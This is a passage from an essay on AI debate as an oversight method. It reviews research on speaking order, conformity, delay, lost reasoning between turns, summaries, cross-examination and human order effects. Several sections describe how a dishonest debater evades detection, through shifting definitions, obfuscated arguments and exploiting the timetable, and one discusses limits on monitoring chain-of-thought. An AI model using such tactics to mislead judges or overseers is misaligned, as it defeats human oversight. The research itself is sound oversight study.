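Here *θ* is the model's general tendency to choose verdict *v*, and *φ* is how well *v* suits the dilemma. The number *s* is 1 if the model itself chose *v* in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so *α* measures inertia. The two *γ* terms measure conformity, since *n*₁ counts the times *v* came up in earlier rounds and *n*₂ counts the agents that have already chosen it in the current round. With simultaneous turns, *n*₂ is always zero. The probability of a verdict is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so each term multiplies the odds of choosing that verdict by a fixed factor.

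| Model | Own verdict in the previous round (*α*) | Each appearance in earlier rounds (*γ*₁) | Each agent choosing it earlier in the same round (*γ*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | × 8.31 | × 1.30 | × 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | × 4.39 | × 1.47 | × 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | × 2.76 | × 0.99 | × 5.21 |

If GPT-4.1 is evenly torn between two verdicts and another agent has just chosen one, its odds of choosing the same one are 9.2 to 1, a probability of about 90%. This fits its behaviour after Claude. It also helps to explain how GPT-4.1 can be the most stubborn model when agents answer simultaneously, since it has already committed to a verdict before it sees another opinion, and the most compliant when they answer in turn, since it often sees another opinion before forming its own. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as stubborn as GPT-4.1, but its odds of choosing a verdict roughly halved once another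 agent had chosen it in the same round.

Newer models also seem to keep their first answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three models, including the GPT-5.6 family and Qwen3.8, discussed 50 questions of political and social opinion. Each model first answered independently, and between 92.2% and 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones. A hostile tone made the models express much more disagreement but rarely led them to change sides. Because Qian did not have them begin one after another, the study does not show whether they would conform as GPT-4.1 did.

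These effects do not carry over to debates before a judge. The agents in both studies were trying to find an answer they could accept and were free to change their positions, so if one gave way, the outcome changed directly. An advocate has a fixed side. Felix cannot conform to Ruth's view of the footbridge, however convincing she is, and hearing her first only gives him something to attack. The order can affect the verdict only through the quality of his attack or the way Ines reads it. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models in the simultaneous debates to concentrate on convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts and reached agreement less often.

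### Whether the replies are needed at all

Two studies from 2026 suggest that judges often get almost nothing from the later exchanges in a debate, in which case speaking order would matter little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares full debates with ones that stop after the opening statements. A stronger model proposes a solution to one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A critic then says whether it agrees, both sides make their case in simultaneous rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right.

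In three of the five pairings of debaters and judge, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher after a debate than after hearing the proposer alone. The score gives equal weight to errors on right and wrong solutions. These pairings included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. In the same three pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. In the other two, debate did not help, with or without rebuttals.

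Even a debate without rebuttals contained one reply to a specific claim, because the critic had seen the proposed solution before responding. Almost all the benefit came from that reply. A critic that is free to agree can also concede, as GPT-4.1 did to Claude. The critics' mistakes were mostly endorsing wrong solutions rather than inventing objections to right ones.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a setup in which two experts never interact. It used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had independently given different answers, one of them correct. The judges were GPT-4o mini and the small Gemma 3 4B.

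| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| Five turns of debate | 49.2% |
| Five turns from each expert, written without seeing the other's | 57.0% |
| Experts looking for the source of their disagreement, free to switch | 62.1% |

Debate led to lower accuracy than separate advice in eight of the twelve combinations of judge, experts and question set. The losses were largest on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, where GPT-4o mini's accuracy with one pair of experts fell from 58.0% to 34.7%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of following a long exchange may have outweighed its benefit to the judges. This seems plausible for such small models, but a stronger judge might learn more from the same transcript. When the researchers tried stronger judges with one of the pairs of experts, debate did slightly better than the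 cooperative method.

The cooperative method in the last row is not a safe replacement for debate. The experts ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o mini accepted what they agreed on in all but two of 607 cases, so its accuracy mostly reflected theirs. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally trying to find the truth, but a judge facing a deceiver cannot assume this. A judge who always believed the better expert of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than with any of the methods.

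### Easy tasks, untrained debaters or no effect

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that their problems were too simple. In the original theory of debate, extra turns help only on problems that one or two exchanges cannot settle. A school mathematics problem usually goes wrong at a single step, which a debater can point out in one speech. But difficulty alone does not make longer exchanges useful. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles that it judged, and the rebuttals still did not change its verdicts. The experiments lack a problem with a long chain of dependent steps, like Alice's prime count. A debate of three rounds cannot show what sequential turns would do on such a problem.

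The debaters may also have been too unskilled to exploit the speaking order. None of these studies trained its debaters to win. Developers had already trained the models to be helpful and honest, which may make it harder for them to defend a false answer. Kenton and colleagues note that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to rebut their opponents' earlier arguments.

Some indirect evidence suggests that debaters' skill matters. Khan and colleagues had models debate the same kind of science-fiction stories as the New York University team, in three rounds of simultaneous speeches of up to 150 words. To make the debaters more persuasive, they generated up to 16 drafts of each speech and kept the one that another model predicted a judge would find most convincing. Arguing for the true answer became a greater advantage as the debaters became more persuasive. With the strongest debaters,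 AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw only the question. Kenton and colleagues also chose the best of several drafts, but this did not clearly improve accuracy on their wider range of tasks. Neither team tested whether speaking order matters more when debaters are more skilful.

The judges are at least as likely a cause. In the five-fact debate, sequential turns help only because Ines treats a missing reply as evidence. The AI judges had no such rule, and some barely checked the arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the weaker judges did less checking themselves when a critic joined the debate. For example, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said. A judge like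 this would probably not notice that Felix had avoided Tuesday.

Debaters do not necessarily reply to what they can see, either. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three models forecast inflation in 100 matched runs. When the models could see one another's contributions from the same round, rather than only from the previous round, the share of turns that explicitly agreed or disagreed with another model rose by 3.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Sequential turns let the second speaker answer the point just made, but Glazer and Rubinstein's result depends on the second speaker having to answer it.

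The experiments could easily have missed a small effect. By a rough calculation, a comparison of two separate samples of 128 questions, with accuracy around 75%, has a margin of error of about eleven percentage points. Pooling all nine of Kenton and colleagues' tasks would reduce it to between three and four points. Using the same questions in both formats makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the six-point loss from sequential to simultaneous turns in the five-fact debate would still be hard to detect on any single task. The evidence makes a large effect on average accuracy unlikely in short debates between untrained models. The experiments provide much less evidence about long disputes, trained deceivers, or judges who hold debaters to a duty to reply.

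These studies changed what each debater could see before writing, but never how long anyone waited, so they provide no direct evidence about delay. A program passes the transcript to the next model as soon as it is ready. If the program waited four days and then passed on the same text, the model would be in the same position, with nothing forgotten and no extra time to think. Among people, speaking in turn makes a slow debate take longer. If Ruth and Felix each need a day to write a speech, three sequential rounds take six days and three simultaneous rounds take three. Unless Ines intends to require them to answer each other's latest point, the experiments with AI debaters give her little reason to wait the extra three days.

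## What AI debaters and judges lose between turns

Unlike a human judge, an AI debater loses nothing over a week's wait if a program restores its session exactly. Programs often restore less, such as the debater's speeches without the reasoning behind them, or only a summary of the speeches. The debater then loses the same information whether the wait lasts two seconds or a week.

### What a model has when its turn begins

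Developers usually reach a model through an online service that treats every request as new. OpenAI calls these requests "independent and stateless", meaning the model keeps nothing from one to the next. The developer's program therefore has to resend the earlier messages or point to a copy the service has stored. At the start of a turn, an AI debater receives its instructions, the debate so far and the latest question, and reads them all from the beginning.

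Most current models also write private reasoning before they answer. Suppose an AI debater takes Ruth's side in the footbridge argument. On Monday it might reason that the 2 March examination was decisive because the damage passed the legal limit that day, and then leave the limit out of its speech, as Ruth did. Whether it still has this reasoning on Friday depends on the model and its settings. The defaults below were current in late 2026, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* and the documentation of Fireworks AI, a company that runs downloadable models for its customers.

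| Models | Is reasoning from earlier turns available? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family | Yes |
| Claude Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos | Yes |
| Earlier Claude models | No |
| Google's Gemini 3 | Yes, if the program sends back an encrypted copy |
| Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 on Fireworks AI | Depends on a setting |

Even a model that normally keeps its reasoning can lose it. OpenAI removes the reasoning when a developer switches to a less capable model or one from another family, or moves the conversation to another organisation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes any reasoning that follows an edited message. It says these removals guard against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic has similar rules for its newest models. According to its *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read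 the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. If the developer switches back to Fable, it can read the reasoning again unless the developer's program has deleted it.

Delay can therefore do some harm indirectly. An organiser has more opportunities in a week than in fifteen minutes to upgrade a model, move the debate to another account or correct a name in an earlier speech. Any of these changes could make a debater lose its earlier reasoning while leaving the visible transcript almost unchanged.

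The judge can't check what a debater has kept from earlier turns. OpenAI and Anthropic return the full reasoning only in encrypted form, with at most a readable summary, and Anthropic uses a different model to write its summaries. In long conversations, developers can also use *compaction*, which replaces much of the history with a shorter version. OpenAI's version carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret. If compaction drops the legal limit, nobody will know until the debater fails to mention it.

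A model can also do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and transcripts can't preserve that part. This may matter little when the same model rereads exactly the same text, because it repeats the same internal calculations. But a different model, a judge or the writer of a summary has only the written text to work from.

This loss affects oversight as well as memory. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. But researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that further scaling or changes in training methods or data could weaken this advantage. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work, so a complete archive of the reasoning would not be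 enough by itself.

### Getting lost in a complete transcript

A model can also use information badly when all of it is still in its context. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks from standard tests and split each instruction into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three.

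Laban and colleagues found that splitting an instruction across turns lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with giving it all at once, across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. Models that received all the pieces in a single list kept 95% of their original score, so rewording wasn't the main cause. Two turns were enough to cause the problem in the two models tested for this. The models' good runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the middle ones. An AI judge that behaved this way while reading a debate turn by turn would settle on a verdict after the opening statements and overlook the rebuttals.

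Reminders helped, but not enough. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the six tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| All at once, in the original words | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then the complete list at the end | 76.6 |

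The model that received the complete list at the end of the conversation scored 14 points lower than the one that received only the list, although both had the same information. The lower-scoring model also had more chances to answer, because a conversation counted as a success if any attempt was right. The most likely explanation is that the earlier conversation, including the model's own mistakes, hurt its performance.

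*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models were capable of the tasks but misread what the user wanted. If so, debaters may be less affected than these models were, because a debater's question and side are fixed from the start, though the judge would still receive the evidence in pieces.

The 39% figure is now out of date. Laban and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers have since learned to train away much of the weakness, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used models' own answers to complete instructions to train them to respond when the same information arrived in pieces. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

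Other experiments still find a loss. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), ten models answered questions without searching for documents, and their average score for matching the correct answers fell by 17%, from 0.230 to 0.190, when the question came in pieces. Letting them search raised the scores but did not close the gap. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared conversations in which a user clarified, rejected or revised a request with single requests for the same thing. Frontier models did worse in the conversations, and the loss could persist or deepen over later turns.

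Two tests with more natural follow-up questions are less conclusive. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 dropped from 75.2 points to 59.0 after the first turn. But the follow-ups may be harder than the opening questions. The *ToolTurns* grader also didn't have the evidence that a model had gathered for earlier requests, so it may have marked down answers that reused that evidence. Newer versions of both models may do better. None of these experiments involved a debate, so it isn't known how much an AI judge loses by reading one turn at a time.

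### Five handovers

Organisers can avoid long transcripts by giving each participant a summary, but then omissions can accumulate. Suppose that each new summary is based only on the previous one, and that each keeps a needed point, such as the legal limit, with probability 0.9. The chance that the point survives five handovers is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If Ruth's case needs two such points, and the losses are independent, both survive only 35% of the time. Each summary would have to keep a single point about 98% of the time for that point to have a 90% chance of surviving all five handovers.

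The calculation assumes that nobody restores a lost point. If Ruth noticed half of the omissions and corrected them immediately, a point's chance of surviving each handover would rise to 0.95, and its chance of surviving all five would rise to 0.77. She can do this only if she still remembers the point. The human Ruth had forgotten it by Friday, and an AI debater working from the same summary as everyone else would not have it either.

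With a full transcript, omissions don't accumulate, because every reader works from the original words. A reader who overlooks one point in ten has a 90% chance of finding the legal limit at the fifth handover, the same as at the first. The invented figures below instead assume that a debater writes each summary, keeping 98% of the points that help their own side and 70% of those that help the other.

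| What the next reader receives | Chance of finding Ruth's point after one handover | After five |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 90% | 90% |
| Neutral summary of the previous summary | 90% | 59% |
| Ruth's summary of her previous summary | 98% | 90% |
| Felix's summary of his previous summary | 70% | 17% |

Felix could also include the point but weaken it, by writing that Ruth "mentions some damage to the cables". He would leave out the claim about the closure order that he dropped on Thursday, which was the best clue to his dishonesty, but Ruth would certainly include it. A summary from each side would therefore protect against omissions better than either one alone, but the judge would then have two conflicting accounts of what the debaters had said. Researchers don't appear to have compared neutral and one-sided summaries in an AI debate.

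There is some evidence that a shorter record can help a model. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether AI assistants still used evidence from earlier in a conversation once the history had grown long, and again after compaction. GPT-5 used the evidence under all three conditions tested on 76 of 100 questions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, stopped using the evidence on 26 questions when the history was long, but used it again after compaction. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, did slightly worse after compaction.

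GPT-4o's results give a rough idea of how good a summary has to be. It scored 90.9 with a clean list, which was a summary with nothing missing, and 76.6 with the same list at the end of a long conversation. If a missing point always led to a wrong answer, a summary that lost one more than about 16% of the time would be worse than the long conversation. A point with a 0.9 chance of surviving each handover would be lost 19% of the time after two handovers. It therefore seems safer to write each summary from the full transcript than from the previous summary, and to let the reader check it against the transcript.

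### Questioning an earlier copy

A debate sometimes works better if a participant doesn't remember what happened later in it. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, mostly about tricky physics problems. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. But dishonest debaters kept evading refutation by using ambiguous words and deciding later what they had meant.

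A version of the prime-counting game shows the trick. Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She splits her total into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

- If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the second figure is right, because 5 and 7 both count. But she has counted 5 twice, so the two figures don't support her total.
- If it excludes 5, the division is sound, but the second figure is wrong, because only 7 counts.

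Alice waits to see which part Bob attacks. If he says she counted 5 twice, she replies she meant to exclude it. If he says only 7 lies between 5 and 10, she replies she meant to include 5. Each reply sounds reasonable, and a judge with little time may not notice that they contradict each other.

Barnes and colleagues therefore let Bob put his question to a copy of Alice from the moment she made the claim. The copy has no record of what came later, so it can't tell which definition will help Alice. If its definition excludes 5, Bob attacks the second figure, and if it includes 5, he attacks the division. If Alice later uses the other definition, he can show the judge the copy's answer. Bob may ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to show. This does little harm to an honest debater, whose answers should all agree. In the physics debates, the same method could establish whether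 "the iceberg" meant only the ice or also the air bubble inside it.

In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle, from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. But Barnes and colleagues worried that, in practice, a sufficiently evasive debater might still escape, and that training could become unstable because debaters would have to be unpredictable to their opponents while staying consistent with their own copies.

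Current AI services make such a copy fairly easy to create. A program can send the model the debate up to the end of Alice's speech, along with the stored reasoning from that point, and then add Bob's question. The program needs the original messages, because a summary written on Friday can't restore the context Alice had on Monday. It also needs the same model, or one that can read the stored reasoning. If the developer has retired the model, the program can only use a different one to guess what Alice meant.

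Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes for copying. The first is to replay the debate from an earlier point whenever someone's answer to a question surprises their opponent. The second, which they had not tested, uses teams of two. In a debate between Felix and Ruth, Felix's partner would leave the room before the start. If Felix later seemed to change a definition, his partner would read the debate only up to the disputed claim and answer the same question. Ruth's partner would then see both answers and guess which came from Felix's partner, and a correct guess would win the debate for Ruth's team. A reader of the proposal objected that a team that expects to lose could issue a challenge at random and still win half the time. The team method would suit a debate by email, since Felix's partner would only have to leave the later messages unread.

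### Arguments too long to check

An earlier copy can reveal only what the debater had in mind at the time. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make what they called an *obfuscated argument*, whose flaw neither side could find. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the mistake is somewhere in a long series of plausible steps. Cross-examining the dishonest debater doesn't help, because that debater doesn't know where the mistake is either.

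Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test can prove that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The liar claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, which is much harder than testing it. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is harder than testing. But they believed they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they had studied.

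To build an obfuscated argument, the liar picks a claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer. After many repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so the judge can't reject an argument just for its length. Any step the judge checks will be right in an honest argument and almost always right in an obfuscated one.

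Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one mistake. If the debate repeatedly splits the argument in half and the honest debater has to guess which half contains the mistake, the debater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly all ten times. Checking 100 steps at random would find the mistake about 10% of the time.

More preparation time helps an honest debater refute such an argument if its length is fixed. At 20 steps an hour, checking all 1,024 steps takes about 51 hours, which is impossible in a live debate but feasible over two weeks. But the liar has the same two weeks, and if nothing limits the length, one more round of splitting doubles the number of steps to 2,048, while the liar has to write out only the branch under discussion. Without a limit, delay therefore probably helps the liar more.

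Even with a limit, extra time may not be enough. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have believed some faulty proofs for years. They also note that debaters with enough time to check every step could write out and check the whole argument without an elaborate debate. That may never be feasible for harder problems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers cases in which an AI can check a short version of an argument, but the version a person could check is too long even for the AI to write out. Theorists have proposed debate protocols to avoid this problem, but it is unclear how well they work in practice.

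A week's wait between turns helps AI debaters build or refute obfuscated arguments only if the organiser also lets them use more computation before each speech.

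## Mock-trial speeches heard a week apart

A human judge forgets during a wait, even if the record stays intact. If Ruth makes her case one Monday and Felix answers the next, Ines, the judge, has just heard Felix but has to remember what Ruth said a week earlier. Psychologists call the advantage of being heard last a *recency effect* and the advantage of being heard first a *primacy effect*. According to an encyclopedia article, *Primacy/Recency Effects*, research on persuasion in the 1950s found both, and sometimes neither. In 1959 two psychologists showed that the same pair of speeches could produce either effect, depending on where a week's delay fell.

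### One lawsuit in two blocks

For *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion*, Miller and Campbell (1959) edited the transcript of a lawsuit, which LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes as a claim for damages over a defective vaporizer. They gathered everything that helped the plaintiff into one block and everything that helped the defendant into another, instead of alternating between the parties as a real trial does. Each block had the speeches of one side's lawyer, the testimony of that side's witnesses and its cross-examination of the other side's witnesses. Readers played the different parts in recordings of about 45 minutes each.

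Some listeners heard the plaintiff's block first and others heard the defendant's, so Miller and Campbell could separate the effect of order from the strength of either case. Primacy here means that people favour the plaintiff more when the plaintiff's block comes first, whichever side most of them prefer. The second block came either immediately after the first or a week later, and listeners gave their opinion of the case either immediately after the second block or a week after it.

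| Gap between the blocks | Gap before the judgment | Side that gained from its position |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | The first |
| One week | None | The second |
| One week | One week | Neither |

The evidence was the same in every row, so a judge whose opinion depended on when the speeches were heard was responding to something other than the merits of the case. The experiment measured opinions rather than accuracy, so it can't show which timetable led to better verdicts.

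### Why forgetting could favour either side

Miller and Campbell based their predictions on the forgetting curve: people forget much of what they learn quickly at first, then more slowly. Listeners therefore remember a speech they have just heard much better than one from a week earlier, but the difference between speeches one and two weeks old is much smaller. Forgetting alone can only favour the more recent speech, so the predictions also depend on a small lasting advantage for whoever speaks first.

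Suppose a speech has a strength of 100 right after it ends, 90 once another speech has followed it, 40 after a week and 30 after two weeks. The first speech also gets a permanent bonus of 10. These numbers are invented. The last column assumes that the probability of Ines accepting a side equals that side's share of the total strength.

| Gap between speeches | Gap before verdict | First speech | Second speech | Chance that the second side wins |
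|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90 + 10 = 100 | 100 | 50% |
| None | One week | 40 + 10 = 50 | 40 | 44% |
| One week | None | 40 + 10 = 50 | 100 | 67% |
| One week | One week | 30 + 10 = 40 | 40 | 50% |

The example reproduces all four results with the same two speeches. In the second row, both speeches have faded equally, so the bonus determines the outcome. In the third row, the first speech has faded far more than the bonus can offset.

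But Miller and Campbell also tested what their listeners remembered, and this did not account for the changes in opinion. *Attitude Change in Relation to the Primacy-Recency Problem and Retention-Acceptance Factors*, a master's thesis by Johnson (1970), reported the same result in a later experiment with arguments about a university's pass-fail grading system. Students' final attitudes correlated only 0.09 with how much of the arguments they recalled, but 0.46 with how far they accepted them. Perhaps listeners lose the impression a speech made on them, rather than the facts in it. If so, a judge who can still list all of Ruth's points may no longer find them persuasive.

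Johnson also failed to reproduce the primacy effect. Students read statements for and against the grading system in one sitting, then gave their opinion either immediately or a week later, and neither group showed an order effect. The thesis did not put a gap between the two sides, so it did not test the recency result in the third row.

### A judge who adjusts as the evidence arrives

A second explanation does without forgetting. In their *belief-adjustment model* (1992), Hogarth and Einhorn proposed that people start from their current belief and move it a little with each new item:

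new belief = old belief + *w* × (*s* − *R*).

Here *s* is the strength of the new evidence, *R* is the reference point the judge compares it with, and *w* is the weight the evidence gets. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, set out a version in which belief runs from 0 to 1, *s* runs from −1 to 1, and *R* is zero. The weight of unfavourable evidence is the old belief itself, and the weight of favourable evidence is one minus the old belief. Evidence of a given strength therefore shifts a belief more when the belief has further to move in that direction.

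Take Ines's belief that broken cables closed the footbridge, starting at 0.5, and give Ruth's speech a strength of 0.5 and Felix's −0.5. If Ruth goes first, the belief moves as follows:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, then 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

If Felix goes first, it moves like this:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

After two equally strong speeches, Ines leans towards whoever spoke last. Adding more rounds doesn't fix this. If Ruth and Felix keep alternating with speeches of the same strength, her belief settles near 1/3 when Felix speaks last and near 2/3 when Ruth does. Splitting the argument into weaker pieces helps more. With strengths of 0.1, her belief settles at about 0.47 or 0.53, depending on who speaks last.

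If Ines instead waits until the end and weighs both speeches together, they cancel out, and she stays at 0.5 in either order. Hogarth and Einhorn still expected order to affect real people. They predicted primacy when people judge a short, simple series at the end. In complex cases they predicted recency, whether people judge after each item or only at the end, because someone who cannot hold all the evidence in mind at once adjusts their judgment step by step.

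The formula counts items and ignores the time between them, but a gap could still matter indirectly, because Ines is likely to form a view of Ruth's speech during a week in which she has heard nothing else. The two explanations differ on the effect of a delay before the verdict. If forgetting is the cause, a further week should remove the second speaker's gain, as it did in Miller and Campbell's last row. The formula gives no reason for the gain to shrink. This result favours forgetting, but only weakly, because it is the absence of a clear effect in one cell of one experiment.

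The model's prediction of recency has held up in several settings where evidence conflicts. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and significant effects even after training designed to help people understand the task. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews the many accounting studies based on the model. No meta-analysis appears to have pooled order effects by length of delay, which would be the most useful figure for designing slow debates.

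### Order effects in recent legal research

When recent experiments on legal evidence find an order effect, it is mostly recency, meaning that later evidence has more influence. But these experiments vary the order of evidence within a single sitting or booklet rather than leaving a week between the sides. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) is the most useful of them for debate. It gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for each side. One group judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and their final judgments averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. The other group judged only after each complete set of four, and the order made no significant difference.

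In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The order effect did not appear there either, with final averages of 60.7% and 55.4%. The last side seems to have gained because people were asked to react to each of its points separately. This contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of a recency effect in complex cases, unless eight pieces of evidence were too few to make the case complex.

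For each person who judged piece by piece, Qiao and Lagnado applied Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) to that person's own previous belief and own estimate of the evidence. The results roughly matched the answers people gave. If the estimates stay the same, Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. So part of the order effect may have come from people finding the same piece of evidence more or less telling depending on what they had already read.

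Professional experience doesn't seem to protect much against order effects. For *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 laypeople in Poland. Each participant read summaries of six real cases, each half incriminating and half exonerating, and rated the suspect's guilt. The ratings showed a clear recency effect, meaning that the half read last had more influence. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between the four groups, although there may have been too few prosecutors and attorneys to detect a difference.

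For half of the cases, participants also rated guilt after the first part, which moved their final ratings further toward the second part. On this evidence, asking Ines for a provisional verdict after Ruth's speech would help Felix. However, Qiao and Lagnado's participants gave a judgment between the two sets and showed no order effect. A mock trial described in Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* also showed no sign that an early leaning made first impressions last. Jurors convicted 32% of the time when the evidence of guilt came first and the exonerating evidence last, compared with 40% when the order was balanced.

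Not all of these shifts would change a verdict. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2022) found a recency effect in 407 law students' ratings of how likely a murder suspect was to be guilty, but not in how many would convict. In a mock criminal case from 2002 that Wojciechowski and colleagues cite, confidence in guilt was 0.72 when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution and 0.75 when the defence came first, a difference of three points, compared with 19 between Qiao and Lagnado's two orders.

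### Would a transcript help?

Miller and Campbell's listeners heard recordings, whereas the judge of an email debate can reread Ruth's first message just before deciding. Rereading would probably weaken the effect of a gap, and might remove it. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the four timetables and giving half of the judges a transcript.

The closest evidence is mixed. The Polish participants read printed booklets when and where they liked over about two weeks, and could turn back at any time. They still favoured the second half. But they were told to read the two parts in order, and Wojciechowski and colleagues could not observe who reread anything. The result shows only that being able to reread a text does not guarantee balanced judgment.

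*Eliminating recency with self-review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002) came closer to testing rereading itself. Staff auditors judging whether a company could stay in business showed a recency effect, which a simple self-review step eliminated. The auditors who did the review were also less likely to choose a report that contradicted their own judgment. If this carries over to debate, a transcript does little unless the judge is made to go back over the case. The judge at New York University who apologised for a lapse "last week" had every quotation on the screen throughout.

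*Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* reports that academics and students gave too much weight to whichever of two research results they saw last. It recommends another remedy, a "time-reversal heuristic". A judge using it would ask whether the verdict would be the same if the speeches had come in the opposite order. This presumably works better for a judge who has just reread the first speech than for one trying to remember it.

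### What a deceiver could do with the calendar

A deceiver who controls the timetable could gain an advantage without finding a better argument. In the invented example, if Felix speaks second, he has a 67% chance of winning when he speaks a week after Ruth and the verdict follows immediately. His chance is 44% when he has to answer Ruth at once and Ines decides a week later. The timetable alone changes his chance by about 22 percentage points. If he speaks first, he would want no gap before Ruth's speech and a long one before the verdict.

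Ruth could use the same trick, so gaps that fall at random would favour neither side on average. But a liar has more reason to try it, and in a debate by email a busy week is excuse enough. Lawyers already use timing as a tactic. Wojciechowski and colleagues note that prosecutors sometimes withhold evidence they should disclose with the indictment and reveal it later, and that most countries do not punish selective disclosure.

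Felix's gain also depends on Ruth having no chance to answer. If she can reply the following day, she speaks last and his speech becomes the older one. He does best when the judge closes the debate straight after his late reply, which is more likely with judges who stop too early. Releasing both speeches of a round together, as the New York University platform did for another reason, would remove most of the advantage, because the two sides' newest arguments would always be the same age. However, that platform also asked the judge for a probability on every turn, much as Qiao and Lagnado did in the condition that produced a recency effect.

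Taking a week to reply can also hurt a speaker if the reply is weak. In an experiment by Barnett and colleagues, two contestants could see five sticks and each showed one to a judge, who had to decide whether the average length was above or below five inches. About two thirds of the 723 participants expected a contestant to show the strongest stick available. When the first contestant showed one only an inch on the favourable side of five, these participants' belief in that contestant's case fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the other participants' belief stayed at 50.1. Ines might similarly reason that someone with a whole week would have sent something better.

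That inference would be right about Felix if he stalled and then had little to say, but unfair to Ruth, who left the legal limit out of her Friday reply only because she had forgotten it.

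## Lying to a partner in real time and over several days

In the mock trials, the speeches stayed the same whatever the timetable, but a real deceiver can adapt a speech to it. If Felix lies to Ines on the telephone, he can hear her hesitate and change his story as he goes. By email, he can spend a day making it consistent. Communication researchers have studied both advantages, mostly with one person lying to another and no opponent present.

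### Pairs with a hidden liar

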